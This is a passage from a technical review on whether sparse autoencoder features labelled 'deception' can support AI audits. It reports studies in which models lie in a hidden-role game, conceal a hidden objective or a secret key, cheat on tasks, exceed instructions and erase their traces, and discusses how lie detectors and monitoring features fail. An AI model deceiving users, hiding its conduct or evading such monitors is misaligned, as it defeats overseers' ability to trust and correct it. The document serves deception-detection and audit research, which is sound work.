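They replace the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction and let the rest of the model run as usual. A separate set of calibration passages determines a pool of features, and the reconstruction may use only those. With probability at least 1 − δ, the original model's average loss on new text, R, satisfies

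R ≤ R̂ + ĝ + Δη̂ + 2Δ√(ln(3/δ)/2N) + Δ√(ln(6/δ)/2N)

R̂ is the measured loss with the restricted reconstruction, and ĝ is the average difference in loss between the original model and the full reconstruction. η̂ is the share of test passages that need a feature outside the pool. Δ is the width of the range of possible losses, and N is the number of test passages. The square-root terms allow for chance variation.

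Suppose R̂ is 5 bits per token, ĝ is 0.4, η̂ is 1%, Δ is 19, N is 10,000 and δ is 0.05. The limit is then 5 + 0.4 + 0.19 + 0.84 = 6.43 bits. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal count a certificate as informative if the limit is below the loss from guessing every token with equal probability. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so that loss is about 15.6 bits and the certificate in this example is informative. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal obtained informative certificates for GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B. In Llama, later layers were much easier to certify than earlier ones.

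Beating a random guess is a weak standard, and the guarantee holds only if the model and the SAE stay fixed, the calibration passages are separate from the test passages, and the test passages are independent samples from the same kind of text as the new text. A certificate based on web pages therefore doesn't cover transcripts of an AI agent. Even on the right kind of text, it limits only the average loss. If the reconstruction fails only on the one passage in 1,000 in which the model lies, the average loss rises by at most 19/1,000 = 0.019 bits.

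Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal explicitly leave the meaning of individual features out of scope. Shuffling all the labels in the dictionary would not change any number in the certificate.

Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* instead tests whether individual features are causally necessary, using paired ablations. A running measure of evidence starts at 1 and tends to grow if the ablations matter. If they don't, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so a researcher can check after every pair and stop at any time. Another procedure limits the expected share of false positives when researchers test many features at once, even if the features are related.

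This suits audits, because nobody knows beforehand how many transcripts will be enough. But the test uses only the feature and the ablations, so a feature that passes with the label "deception" would also pass with the label "court reports of financial fraud".

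## Do features labelled as deception respond when a model deceives?

The most direct way to test a "deception" label is to get a model to lie and check whether the feature activates. DeLeeuw and colleagues did this with a game adapted from *Secret Hitler*, in which players hide which side they are on. The deception features mostly stayed inactive, but the experiment was small. Other researchers have found signs of deception by looking at many features at once.

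### A game that rewards lying

In *The Secret Agenda*, the model reads a history of the game and makes a single speech. It plays the secret leader of the Fascists, and its side wins if the other players elect it president. Two players ask whether it is a Liberal or a Fascist. The model is told that the rules forbid lying in speeches but that nobody enforces this, and it is instructed to care only about winning.

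All 38 models lied at least once. Claude Opus 4, for example, promised to answer "directly and honestly" and then claimed to be a Liberal. How often each model lied is much less certain, because each had only 2 to 30 trials and some records were lost when a hosting platform closed.

There is less evidence about features. For Gemma 2, the researchers used a dictionary of about 16,000 features from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs, and searched its labels for words such as "deception" and "dishonesty". Only feature 5665, about secrecy in interactions, was reliably active during the lies. Features 14971 ("deception and betrayal"), 6442 ("deception and manipulation"), 1741 (falsehoods in political speech) and 10248 (misinformation in news) were inactive in most examples.

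DeLeeuw and colleagues don't report how many lies they checked, how active the features were, or which layer the dictionary covers. They also report no comparison with honest speeches. A player with a hidden role has a secret whether or not it lies, so the secrecy feature might be just as active when a Liberal tells the truth.

They also found that the features labelled as deception did not respond to transcripts from an earlier experiment, in which GPT-4 played a stock trader and hid its insider trading from a manager. Because Gemma was only processing another model's lies, this result doesn't test the conduct claim, though it counts somewhat against the topic claim.

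The researchers then tried to stop Llama 3.3 70B from lying by steering more than 100 features. They used a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire that could set each feature anywhere from −1 (fully suppressed) to +1, and they replaced the political parties with snails and slugs. The model kept lying about its side even with deception features at −1. It lied at both extremes of the feature for "tactical deception and misdirection methods". The tool did work on simpler concepts, since turning down a banana feature stopped the model from mentioning bananas.

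An appendix describes three exceptions. Suppressing three features together sometimes prevented the lie but made the text badly incoherent. Turning up a feature for "articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty confessions, which the label gave no reason to expect. Turning up "People falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie in response to prompts that otherwise got honest answers. This is some evidence that at least one deception-related feature can cause lying, although its label refers to people being deceived.

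### Why might the features have stayed silent?

The labels may be right about the topic but unrelated to the model's own conduct. For example, Neuronpedia labels one feature of Llama 3.1 8B "references to deception or inauthenticity in relationships". The sentence "I am a Liberal" doesn't refer to deception, and an honest player would say the same thing. If this explanation is correct, such features should still be active on the game's instructions, which discuss deception at length in the full version. If they were inactive there, that would suggest the labels are wrong about the topic too. DeLeeuw and colleagues don't report activity on the instructions separately.

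Alternatively, the dictionary may have no feature for this kind of lie. A dictionary of 16,000 features is small, and Templeton and colleagues found gaps in one with 34 million. Researchers can check this by training one classifier on the raw activations and another on all the features. If only the first can distinguish lies from honest answers, the dictionary has lost the information.

Lying in a game may also differ from other lying. The person who wrote the prompt knows the model's role and has told it to win, so the speech deceives only imaginary players. The model's internal activity could be more like what occurs when it writes dialogue for a dishonest character than when it hides a failed test from a user. DeLeeuw and colleagues accept that they can't draw conclusions about spontaneous deception because they instructed the model to win. Separating this explanation from the others would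 require checking the same features during lies outside a game.

The steering results may have other explanations. DeLeeuw and colleagues suggest that features for lying may be so closely tied to the ability to play that suppressing them ruins both. A model can also resist steering. *Endogenous Steering Resistance in Language Models* (2026) studies cases in which a steered model corrects itself partway through an answer. But without special prompting, Llama 3.3 70B attempted this in only 7.4% of cases, so resistance probably doesn't explain failures across 100 features.

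### Keeping a secret

The strongest steering result for labelled features also concerns secrecy. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* tests the small model Qwen3-4B on 100 prompts. Each prompt gives the model a secret key and tells it to keep the key hidden, and the user then asks for it. The researchers counted every reply that didn't reveal the key as deceptive, even an open refusal such as "I can't share that".

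Steering "secrets/confidentiality" and "Obscuring information" downwards together made the model reveal the key in every case where it had previously withheld it, compared with an average of 45.8% for control pairs. Steering the two features upwards made the model withhold the key in 17.3% of the cases where it had previously revealed it, compared with 3.7% for the controls. The controls were a strict test because they came from the same list of ten frequently active features that had already changed the model's replies.

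The downward steering was very strong, though. The formula subtracts five times a feature's activity, which leaves it at minus four times its original value. Features don't normally take negative values, so this is a much bigger disturbance than switching them off.

The results support the two labels as written, but not the paper's name for the whole group, "deception features", because a model can follow an instruction to keep a secret without misleading anyone.

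### Signals spread over many features

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested whether deception-related features could work together as a lie detector. They searched the feature labels in an existing dictionary for a list of keywords and found 1,598 matches. They summarised each feature by its highest, lowest and average activity over a reply, and trained a logistic regression on these numbers to tell deceptive replies from truthful ones. The regression reached an AUC of 0.903 (guessing gives 0.5).

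This is a real signal, but a logistic regression on the raw activations reached 0.993. The raw activations were still much better with only 300 labelled examples, although the features' labels might have been expected to help most when training data was scarce, since they point the classifier towards relevant features.

The keywords were also very broad. Besides "Deceit" and "Fraud", they included "Honest", "Trust", "Juggle" and "Probable". Some, such as "Integrit", were only parts of words, so the search may also have matched "Forge" in "forget" or "lying" in "underlying".

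A good score for such a classifier doesn't validate any of the labels. The classifier computes

s = b + Σ w_i x_i

Here x_i is a number describing a feature's activity, w_i is its weight, and b is a constant. Training finds the weights that best separate the examples, without using the feature labels. The feature labelled "deception" could have a weight of zero while those labelled "Honest" and "Juggle" contributed most to separating them.

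Many nearly useless features can also add up to a good detector. Suppose there are n independent features with normally distributed activity, and the average of each is d standard deviations higher for deceptive replies. One feature alone has an AUC of Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Adding all of them together gives

AUC = Φ(d√n / √2)

With n = 1,598 and d = 0.046, a single feature has an AUC of 0.513, barely better than guessing, but the sum has an AUC of 0.903. Cundy and Gleave's result is therefore possible even if no single feature is a useful sign of deception. This calculation doesn't estimate what happened in their experiment, because real features overlap and differ in strength. Testing whether the labels helped would require training the same classifier on 1,598 randomly chosen features.

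DeLeeuw and colleagues reported a similar success with unlabelled features. They gave Llama 70B 149 prompts about insider trading and found that the features' activity separated responses that made the trade from responses that refused. Making an illegal trade isn't the same as lying about it, though, and a reader can tell the two groups apart by reading the responses. In a second dictionary, for Llama 8B, the features that differed most included "Securities market regulation" and "Trade execution code patterns".

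An informal experiment came closer to testing concealment. It used a public copy of the model with a hidden objective that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues designed for their audit, and a dataset of 3,573 prompts, each with one reply that conceals the objective and one that admits it. Of 65,536 features, 43 reportedly differed between the two kinds of reply at p below about 0.00000076, a threshold adjusted for the number of features tested. The published list is not entirely reliable, because one of the five examples, feature 4028, has a p-value of 0.0000045, which is above the threshold.

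Searching the labels for "deception" would probably have missed the two features the experimenter described. Feature 6725 was most active on stock phrases such as "As an AI language model", and feature 53054 on replies that praise the question before avoiding it. Both patterns are signs of an evasive style, but an honest assistant may also use them.

The test's setup also suggests that the features respond to the style of a reply rather than to the model's conduct. The model processed each reply without the question, so it wasn't concealing anything when the features were measured. When the whole conversation was included, the effect disappeared. For feature 53054, half of the difference remained in the original Llama model, which had no hidden objective to conceal. But the difference for feature 33404 disappeared in that model, so training the model to conceal had changed at least some of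 what the features responded to.

Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, asked models to judge whether statements were true after giving them an honest, neutral or deceptive instruction. On simple statements, Llama 3.1 8B was right 97% of the time with the honest instruction and 10% with the deceptive one. The deceptive instruction also changed the SAE features substantially, mostly in the early and middle layers, while the honest and neutral instructions produced similar activity. Several individual features consistently flipped.

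The deceptive prompt tells the model that it is "dishonest", must be "deceptive" and should assess the statement "incorrectly". Those words could flip a feature for the topic of dishonesty, and the task could flip a feature for reversing an answer. A useful comparison would be a prompt that contains the same words but asks for the correct answer. Long and colleagues also found that a classifier could predict the model's answer from its activations under all three instructions, but the answer doesn't show whether the model is being deceptive.

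### The same detector on a different lie

A detector may also work only on the kind of lie it was trained on. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained classifiers on 1,000 examples from Cundy and Gleave's dataset and tested them on four other kinds of lie. They compared classifiers that used the raw activations at layer 31 of Gemma 2 27B with classifiers that used all 131,072 features of a dictionary for the same layer. The table gives AUCs for logistic regression.

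| Lie in the test set | Raw activations | SAE features | Raw, trained on same lie | SAE, trained on same lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model tries to convince a user of something false about itself | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| It denies knowing the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| It picks a wrong answer to a question in a harmful context | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| It denies knowing how to do something dangerous | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

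The last two columns give an optimistic upper limit. For these, Moustafa and colleagues added a follow-up question about whether the model had been deceptive, then trained a classifier on half of each test set and tested it on the other half.

The SAE features did about as well as the raw activations, so this dictionary seems to have kept most of the information that a simple classifier can use. Cundy and Gleave may have found a larger gap partly because they used only 1,598 features. For *The Secret Agenda*, the similar performance makes it a little less likely that the dictionary had lost all trace of the lies, though Gemma Scope's smaller dictionary might have. It doesn't make it more likely that a single feature represents deception, since the information could be spread over thousands of features.

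Both classifiers failed on three of the four lies. An AUC of 0.31 is worse than guessing, because the classifier usually ranked the lie as more honest than the truthful reply. The same reversal was stronger in Mistral Small 3.1 24B, where logistic regression on the raw activations scored 0.13 and 0.14 at two depths. This may be because denying dangerous knowledge resembles the cautious language of an honest refusal.

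The kind of lie in the training data also mattered. Moustafa and colleagues trained separate classifiers on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and the best one depended on the test set and the layer. A classifier trained on a mixture of all three was never the best. If a model represents these kinds of lies so differently, a feature could be a good indicator of fabrication but be inactive or misleading when the model omits something.

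### Deception features and claims of consciousness

In the widely discussed *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) relied on deception labels to interpret what a model said about itself. They told models to focus on their own focusing and then asked about their experience. Most of the models described some kind of experience after this prompt, but they almost never did after control prompts about Roman history or the concept of consciousness.

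The researchers wanted to know whether Llama 3.3 70B was only playing a role. In each trial, they used Goodfire's tool to suppress or amplify two to four of six features, which had labels such as "Acts of deception and dishonesty" and "The assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona", and asked the model whether it was conscious. The model said yes in 96% of the 50 trials with features suppressed and 16% of the 50 with features amplified.

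Berg and colleagues suggest that the model may be role-playing when it denies being conscious. They reason that if its claims to be conscious were role-play, amplifying role-play should have produced more of them. This argument works only if the labels are right. One of the six features is labelled "Instructions to maintain roleplay by concealing artificial nature", and amplifying it made the model more likely to deny being conscious. Typical denials included "I am a machine", which reveals an artificial nature instead of concealing it. The denials could be a pretence, as Berg and colleagues propose, but the label could also be wrong.

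Berg and colleagues checked the labels by steering the same features on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The model answered truthfully 44% of the time with the features suppressed and 20% with them amplified. It did better with suppression in 28 of 29 categories, which is good evidence that the features affect the accuracy of answers. But repeating a misconception isn't necessarily lying. They also report no score for the model without steering, so the difference might arise mainly because amplification damages its answers.

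Another concern was that suppressing the features might simply weaken the training that teaches models to deny being conscious. Berg and colleagues found that suppression produced no claims of experience after any of the control prompts and didn't make the model more willing to write violent, sexual or otherwise objectionable text. These results are evidence against a general weakening of the model's training, but they don't rule out a narrower effect on denials of consciousness. The researchers acknowledge that suppression may still interfere with the training to some extent.

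At least one critic has asked whether Berg and colleagues turned off something other than deception, and one possibility is that they affected refusal. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studies whether models can report concepts that researchers have added to their activations, and finds that removing a direction associated with refusal increases such reports. It warns that this could produce convincing but unfaithful reports. If Berg and colleagues' features overlap with that direction, suppressing them might make the model say yes more often without making it more honest.

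The most obvious control missing from Berg and colleagues' report is steering unrelated features by the same amount. *Endogenous Steering Resistance in Language Models* includes a similar control on the same Llama model. Setting 26 features associated with self-correction to zero reduced fresh attempts by 25%, while setting random features to zero didn't reduce them.

Their study is also hard to reconcile with *The Secret Agenda*. Both teams steered a feature labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods" in Llama 3.3 70B. If suppressing it makes the model honest, the model should have stopped lying about being a snail in the *Secret Agenda* game, but it didn't. The settings and tasks differed, and honesty in a game may work differently from honesty about oneself. Still, the game result is a reason not to treat the feature as a general control for honesty.

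Other descriptions of the study mostly omitted these doubts. AE Studio, where the researchers work, wrote of "deception- and roleplay-related circuits" in its summary. The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote that adjusting the features changes how much the model tends to role-play or deceive.

A simpler experiment could test the interpretation directly by measuring the deception features without steering. If the model is pretending when it denies being conscious, the features should be active during those denials and less active when it truthfully denies something else, such as being a bicycle. Berg and colleagues don't report such a measurement.

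Repeating Berg and colleagues' study is now harder. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* carries a February 2026 notice that the company has deprecated its SAE interface and API. A Goodfire dictionary for layer 50 of the model is still on Neuronpedia, but a different explainer wrote at least some of its labels. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, for example, labelled feature 33610 "will not lie". Berg and colleagues identify their six features by label, not index number, so a researcher would first have to work out which ones they were.

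## Does a label still hold when the model or the dictionary changes?

An index number identifies a feature only within one dictionary. Researchers train each dictionary on one snapshot of the model (its saved weights at one moment in training), but an audit is usually about the model that the developer releases. If the developer trains the model further, the same feature may respond to different text or have different effects. If researchers train a new dictionary, the old index number may belong to an unrelated feature.

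### Several versions of Mythos Preview

Anthropic used an SAE from a single post-training snapshot to study several early versions of Mythos Preview. The labels may not fit all of those versions, and Anthropic's description of its methods doesn't mention checking them on each one. Even if the labels fit, findings about the early versions may not apply to the release. Anthropic warns that the behaviour it describes may not represent the final version, in which it saw no cover-ups.

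A finding from Anthropic gives reason to doubt that a label still holds after the model changes. The researchers cut off transcripts just before the model misbehaved, and had both the pretrained and the final model continue them. The final model cheated on tasks and exceeded its instructions more often, but was slightly less likely to conceal things or take destructive actions. The researchers had little success finding features that could explain these differences, partly because the effects of individual features often changed during post-training. They also found no clear relationship between a feature's effect on behaviour and how much its activity had risen or fallen.

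Suppose post-training raises a feature's average activity from 2 to 3 and changes its effect on the score for a forbidden action from +0.1 to −0.1 per unit of activity. The feature's contribution to the score then changes from +0.2 to −0.3. An auditor who looked only at the activity would conclude that the feature was raising the score more than before, when it was now lowering it.

### What carries over after fine-tuning

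Training a new SAE for every version of a model takes a lot of compute, so researchers often reuse one trained on the base model, the version before post-training. They usually check first whether the old SAE can still reconstruct the new model's activations.

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, tested dictionaries on six models at three depths. The share of variation that the dictionaries missed rose by about 5% when the text changed from web pages to chats, and by another 2% to 3% when the chat model replaced the base model. The change in text therefore had a larger effect than the chat model's extra training.

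Dictionaries transfer less well in some other cases. *DLM-Scope* (2026) found that the base dictionary for Dream-7B, a model that writes by filling in masked tokens, transferred well except at the deepest layer. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a dictionary for the base version of Qwen3-1.7B captured only about 50% of the variation in the instruction-tuned version. An earlier check gave 82%, but it used activations from the wrong layer. The researchers relied instead on an intervention that worked in all 30 test cases. This is good evidence that the features have an effect, but it doesn't show what activates them.

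Good reconstruction doesn't show that the labels still fit either, because the dictionary may reconstruct the activations with different features. Galichin and colleagues ran the same text through each base model and its chat version, and selected the 13% to 17% of tokens on which the two models' activations differed most. For each token, they divided the number of features active in both models by the number active in at least one. These ratios ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. Each SAE allows 100 active features per token, so the two models shared about 18 to 67 of them. Some of the difference may come from weak features that only just made the top 100 in one of the models.

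Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, compared raw activations and features directly. Chopra fine-tuned four copies of Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, each on a different task, and measured how similar their activations were to the original's. The measure was cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The table gives the results at the end of training, with the largest of three dictionaries.

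| Task | Raw activations, layer 7 | Features, layer 7 | Raw activations, layer 22 | Features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Using software tools | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

Features can change a lot during fine-tuning even when the raw activations barely change, so an auditor can't take similar raw activations as a sign that the features are unchanged. Suppose a token's activation is (10, 2, 0) before fine-tuning and (10, 0, 2) afterwards. The cosine similarity is 100/104, or 0.96. But if the 10 is the same for every token, the SAE can subtract it as a fixed offset. One feature then represents the second number and another represents the third, so their activity goes from (2, 0)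 to (0, 2), with a cosine similarity of 0.

However, a feature's activity can change while its label stays accurate. If fine-tuning teaches a model to answer in one word, a feature for long explanations should become less active, but the label may still be correct. To tell whether the label has failed or only the model has changed, an auditor needs passages where the label clearly implies how active the feature should be, whatever the model has learned.

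Chopra's study has no such test. It describes the affected features with Neuronpedia's labels for the original model, and reports that every kind of fine-tuning also disrupted features labeled as unrelated trivia. This may be a real side effect, but it could also mean some labels were wrong.

The refusal experiment by Galichin and colleagues is better evidence that a feature's role can change. They ranked the features of Gemma 2 2B by how much more active each was on harmful requests than on harmless ones, once in the base model and once in the chat model. Only five features were in the top 64 of both lists. They then combined features from each list to approximate the direction that controls refusal. Removing the direction built from the chat model's list from the chat model's activations reduced the share of safe responses from 100% to about 10%, while removing the one built from the base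 model's list reduced it only to about 70%.

Some of the difference between the lists may come from the prompts, since the chat model received its usual chat format and the base model didn't. Still, features that didn't stand out on harmful requests in the base model became important for refusing those requests in the chat model. Galichin and colleagues didn't label these features, but someone labeling them from the base model's top-activating examples could easily leave out any mention of harm.

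### When researchers retrain the dictionary

Index numbers don't carry over to a new dictionary because the order of its features is arbitrary. Shuffling an SAE's features doesn't affect its reconstructions, as long as the encoder and decoder are reordered in the same way. Feature 4127 in one dictionary therefore has no special connection with feature 4127 in the next.

A more serious problem is that some features don't reappear at all. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. They then matched the features one to one to maximize average similarity, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A feature counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at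 least 0.7 in each.

By this standard, the SAEs shared 42% of about 33,000 features for Pythia-160M, but 30% of about 131,000 for Llama 3 8B. Overlap was lower for larger dictionaries and rose with longer training. Even among nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of an average dictionary's features appeared in none of the other eight.

Many of the unshared features had good labels. One, labeled "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", had a detection score of 0.865. Its assigned partner in the other SAE responded to single characters or small groups of characters inside longer words, and the two features had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. The researchers picked this pair to show that a feature can be easy to label in one run and missing from another.

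In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, to estimate how often each feature reappears. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the feature's own. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The overlap is higher than in Llama partly because the dictionary is smaller and the test ignores the encoder.

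The features that rarely reappeared had little effect on reconstruction or on the model's predictions. Among features with reasonably good label scores, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable features and 11% of the labels for stable ones. GPT-5 could distinguish the two groups with 88% accuracy using only the labels. A label such as "the substring 'Tro' at the start of words" therefore suggests that the feature may not reappear after retraining.

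Rare features are also less stable. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, paired the features of independently trained SAEs for Pythia-160M. The average cosine similarity between paired features was 0.96 for the most frequently active features but 0.51 for the rarest. Any features that represent concealment may be among the rarest.

The type of SAE matters too, but researchers disagree about which is most consistent. Gerasimov and colleagues found that 81% of features were stable in a standard SAE, compared with 52% in a TopK SAE, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features for each token. The standard SAE captured 83% of the variation, and the TopK SAE captured 89%. Paulo and Belrose also found standard SAEs more consistent, while Song and colleagues found the opposite. Song and colleagues had tuned each type for consistency, and their standard SAEs had many rarely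 active features, which lowered the average consistency.

If a feature disappears, the model may still represent the same information. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features from different runs occupied much the same region of activation space, although their individual directions differed. Two runs can divide the same region in different ways. In an artificial test with 80 features that had independent directions and 20 that all lay in one plane, the 80 reappeared almost every time, but the 20 reappeared only about 25% of the time.

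An auditor who can't find the old "concealment" feature in a new dictionary shouldn't conclude that the model no longer represents concealment. The new dictionary may split what the old feature captured across several features, and the old label may not fit any of them.

### Matching old features to new ones

The usual way to find a feature's successor is to compare decoder directions, but a close match can still have a different meaning. In the earlier fraud example, the direction (0, 1) stood for cryptocurrency and (0.6, 0.8) for cryptocurrency fraud. Both have length one, so their cosine similarity is 0 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, above the usual threshold of 0.7. If the old dictionary had only the fraud feature and the new one had only the cryptocurrency feature, an auditor who copied the old label to the new feature would report fraud whenever the model discussed cryptocurrency.

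Song and colleagues tested whether features with similar directions have similar labels. They had a language model rate how close in meaning the labels of paired features were, from 1 to 10. The average rating was 1.7 for pairs with a cosine similarity below about 0.11 and 8.3 for pairs above 0.58. But the top group spans similarities from 0.58 to almost 1 and includes 83% of all pairs, and its average comes from only 20 of them. The result therefore doesn't show how well labels agree near 0.7, where auditors most need to know.

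The decoder direction also doesn't determine when a feature is active, which depends on the encoder and the model's activations. The verbalizer that Meng and colleagues trained works on separately trained dictionaries without matching, but it has the same limitation. If fine-tuning changes which text activates a feature but not its direction, the verbalizer will still write the same label.

The alternative is to run the same text through both versions and correlate the features' activity. *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging* (2024) reports that features in small models correlated less strongly after fine-tuning than one would expect between two similar models trained on identical data. Correlation compares when the features are active, which is what a label usually describes, but the result depends on the text. If every cryptocurrency passage in the corpus describes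 a fraud, the two features in the example could have a correlation of 1, because only a passage about honest cryptocurrency trading would separate them.

Features with matching activity can have different effects. Guo and colleagues showed this with two features that always have the same value, although only one affects the output. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) studied six models and three families of SAE, and found that a feature for a particular token could be necessary for predicting that token in one family and redundant in another, even on the same model. The paper advises researchers to repeat their ablations whenever they switch SAE families.

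### Checks before reusing a label

An auditor could justify reusing a label with these checks:

- **Reconstruction:** Measure how well the dictionary reconstructs the released model's activations, at the layer it was built for and on text like the audit's transcripts.
- **Direction:** For a retrained dictionary, compare both encoder and decoder directions, and report the second-best match as well as the best.
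- **Activity:** Run the same passages through the old and new versions, including near misses that would separate the label from its closest alternatives.
- **Fit:** Collect new top-activating examples from the released model, and score the old label on passages that played no part in the matching.
- **Effects:** If the conclusion says that the feature causes something, repeat the steering or ablation in the released model.

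The direction check is unnecessary when the dictionary stays the same and only the model changes. If the audit's conclusion is about an early version, the auditor should run the other checks on that version rather than on the released one. For Mythos Preview, that would mean testing the "strategic manipulation" label on the version that erased its traces.

If the old label fails, generating a new one costs less than a cent. Good test passages take much more work, but they don't depend on any particular dictionary, so an auditor can reuse them for the next release.

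## What evidence must stand behind a label before an audit can rely on it?

An auditor who writes that a feature responds to text about deception needs far less evidence than one who writes that the model knew it was deceiving a user. Engineers who certify safety-critical systems handle such differences with an assurance case, a document that breaks a conclusion into smaller claims and connects each to its evidence. *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (Moghaddam, 2026) proposes software that rejects any claim without evidence unless the claim's author marks it as an assumption for a person to approve. In most audits, the sentence "The model's deception feature was active" would require marking several assumptions: that the feature belongs to the model under audit, that the label fits the feature, and that it fits on the kind of text the audit is about.

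### Identity and origin

A number such as "Feature 4127" identifies a feature only within a particular model snapshot, layer and dictionary. Published safety cases are already strict about model versions. In a worked example in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), an imaginary company that moves its AI system from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 2.6 has to revalidate the system before it can merge code again. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which is about robots, asks for a list of the changes that would require revalidation. It makes sense to revalidate labels too, since fine-tuning the model or retraining the dictionary can make them wrong.

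The origin of a label is harder to document because several people or programs may work on it. The World Wide Web Consortium's *PROV-DM* (2013) provides a general format for recording such histories. It describes entities, the activities that use or produce them, and the agents responsible. For a label, the passages, the prompt and the label itself are entities. The explainer's run, which used the passages and prompt to produce the label, is an activity, and the person who started the run is an agent. If someone later shortens "hiding something from another person" to "deception", that edit is a new activity and the shorter label is a new entity derived from the old one. A reader can then see both wordings and who made the change.

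Moghaddam says the record for anything a language model wrote should include the model and its version, the version of the prompt, the sources the model received, and any human edits. Neuronpedia's pages include some of these details.

An auditor needs to know a label's origin mainly to know which evidence the explainer has already used. *Case Study*, an unsigned web page that assesses SAE features against standards from several sciences, points out that top-activating examples can't confirm a label that someone wrote from those same examples. An auditor who doesn't know where a label came from could easily test it on the examples used to write it. The label would appear to pass, but the topic claim would have no support beyond the explainer's first guess.

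### What an intact record leaves open

Vonderhaar, Couder and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* that developers can verify that a system is interpretable by checking that they saved the right records. In one experiment, the researchers used the saved data and processing steps from a linear regression to repeat it in Excel, and got the same line.

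This works for a regression because the data and the method fully determine the line, and the line is the whole model. Repeating an explainer's run shows much less, because at best it produces the same label again, whether or not the label is correct.

Protecting the record against tampering doesn't help with this either. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes a log in which every entry includes a hash of its own content and of the previous entry's hash. If someone alters an old entry, its hash no longer matches. In 2,000 trials, the software detected every entry that Nakrani edited, moved, deleted or inserted.

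Nakrani acknowledges that auditors can use the log to check whether anyone changed the record afterwards, but not whether the record was true to begin with. Nakrani also notes that someone who controls the storage could change the record and recompute every hash, unless a copy of the latest hash is kept out of their reach.

For feature labels, dishonest or careless recording is probably a bigger risk than later tampering with the log. An auditor could score a label on five sets of passages and log only the best result, and the log would still be intact. Auditors could reduce this risk by logging the test plan before running the test, including the number of runs and the result that would count against the label, and giving the hash of that entry to an outsider. This would make it harder to change the criteria after seeing the results, though someone could still run the test in secret first.

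### Topic and conduct

To support the claim that a feature responds to a topic such as deception, an auditor needs a score on new passages that beats both shuffled labels and rules that don't use the label. Without these controls, the score may reflect how the test was built. The auditor also needs near misses chosen to separate the label from its closest rivals, which aren't always obvious. *Case Study* suggests that a "deception" feature might instead respond to formal language combined with negation, or to long sentences. If nobody has tried to refute the label "text about deception", the evidence for it covers only the passages the explainer saw.

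Even good evidence for a label covers only the kind of text used in the tests. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists representativeness as a criterion for evidence, along with independence, coverage, recency and reproducibility. If a label has been tested only on web pages, the evidence isn't representative of an AI agent's transcripts, even if the label passed every test.

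To support the conduct claim, auditors need cases from the audited setting in which evidence other than the feature shows whether the model deceived anyone. If an agent reports that it ran twelve tests, for example, they can check the computer's log. They should compare false reports with accurate ones from the same tasks. Otherwise, a feature that responds to difficult tasks might seem to detect lies, because models may misreport difficult work more often.

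Lamsiyah and colleagues also ask for a comparison with a classifier that uses the original activations and has the same information. A feature that performs worse than the classifier can still be useful, but the auditor then has to explain why the audit didn't use the classifier.

The conduct claim doesn't depend on the label. A feature that responds to apologies might predict false reports very well. The auditor could cite that feature by number and give its error rates without calling it "deception."

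### Cause and knowledge

To support the cause claim, an auditor has to intervene on the feature. How the auditor does this affects the result, because an SAE never reconstructs the activations perfectly. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend changing only the part that the features account for:

h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

Here h is the original activation, D is the table of decoder directions, z is the features' activity, and z′ is their activity after the edit. This edit keeps whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. If the auditor instead replaced h with an edited reconstruction, that part would be lost, and its loss alone might change the model's behavior.

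Even a careful intervention can mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny model whose activation has three numbers and whose output is the sum of the second and third. The activation is (2, 0, 1) in case A and (0, 0, 0) in case B, so the outputs are 1 and 0. The first number doesn't affect the output and the second is zero in both cases, so the third accounts for the whole difference.

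The direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 combines the first two numbers. Copying the part of A along v into B gives (1, 1, 0), and the output rises to 1. The direction appears to cause the output, although the third number is still zero.
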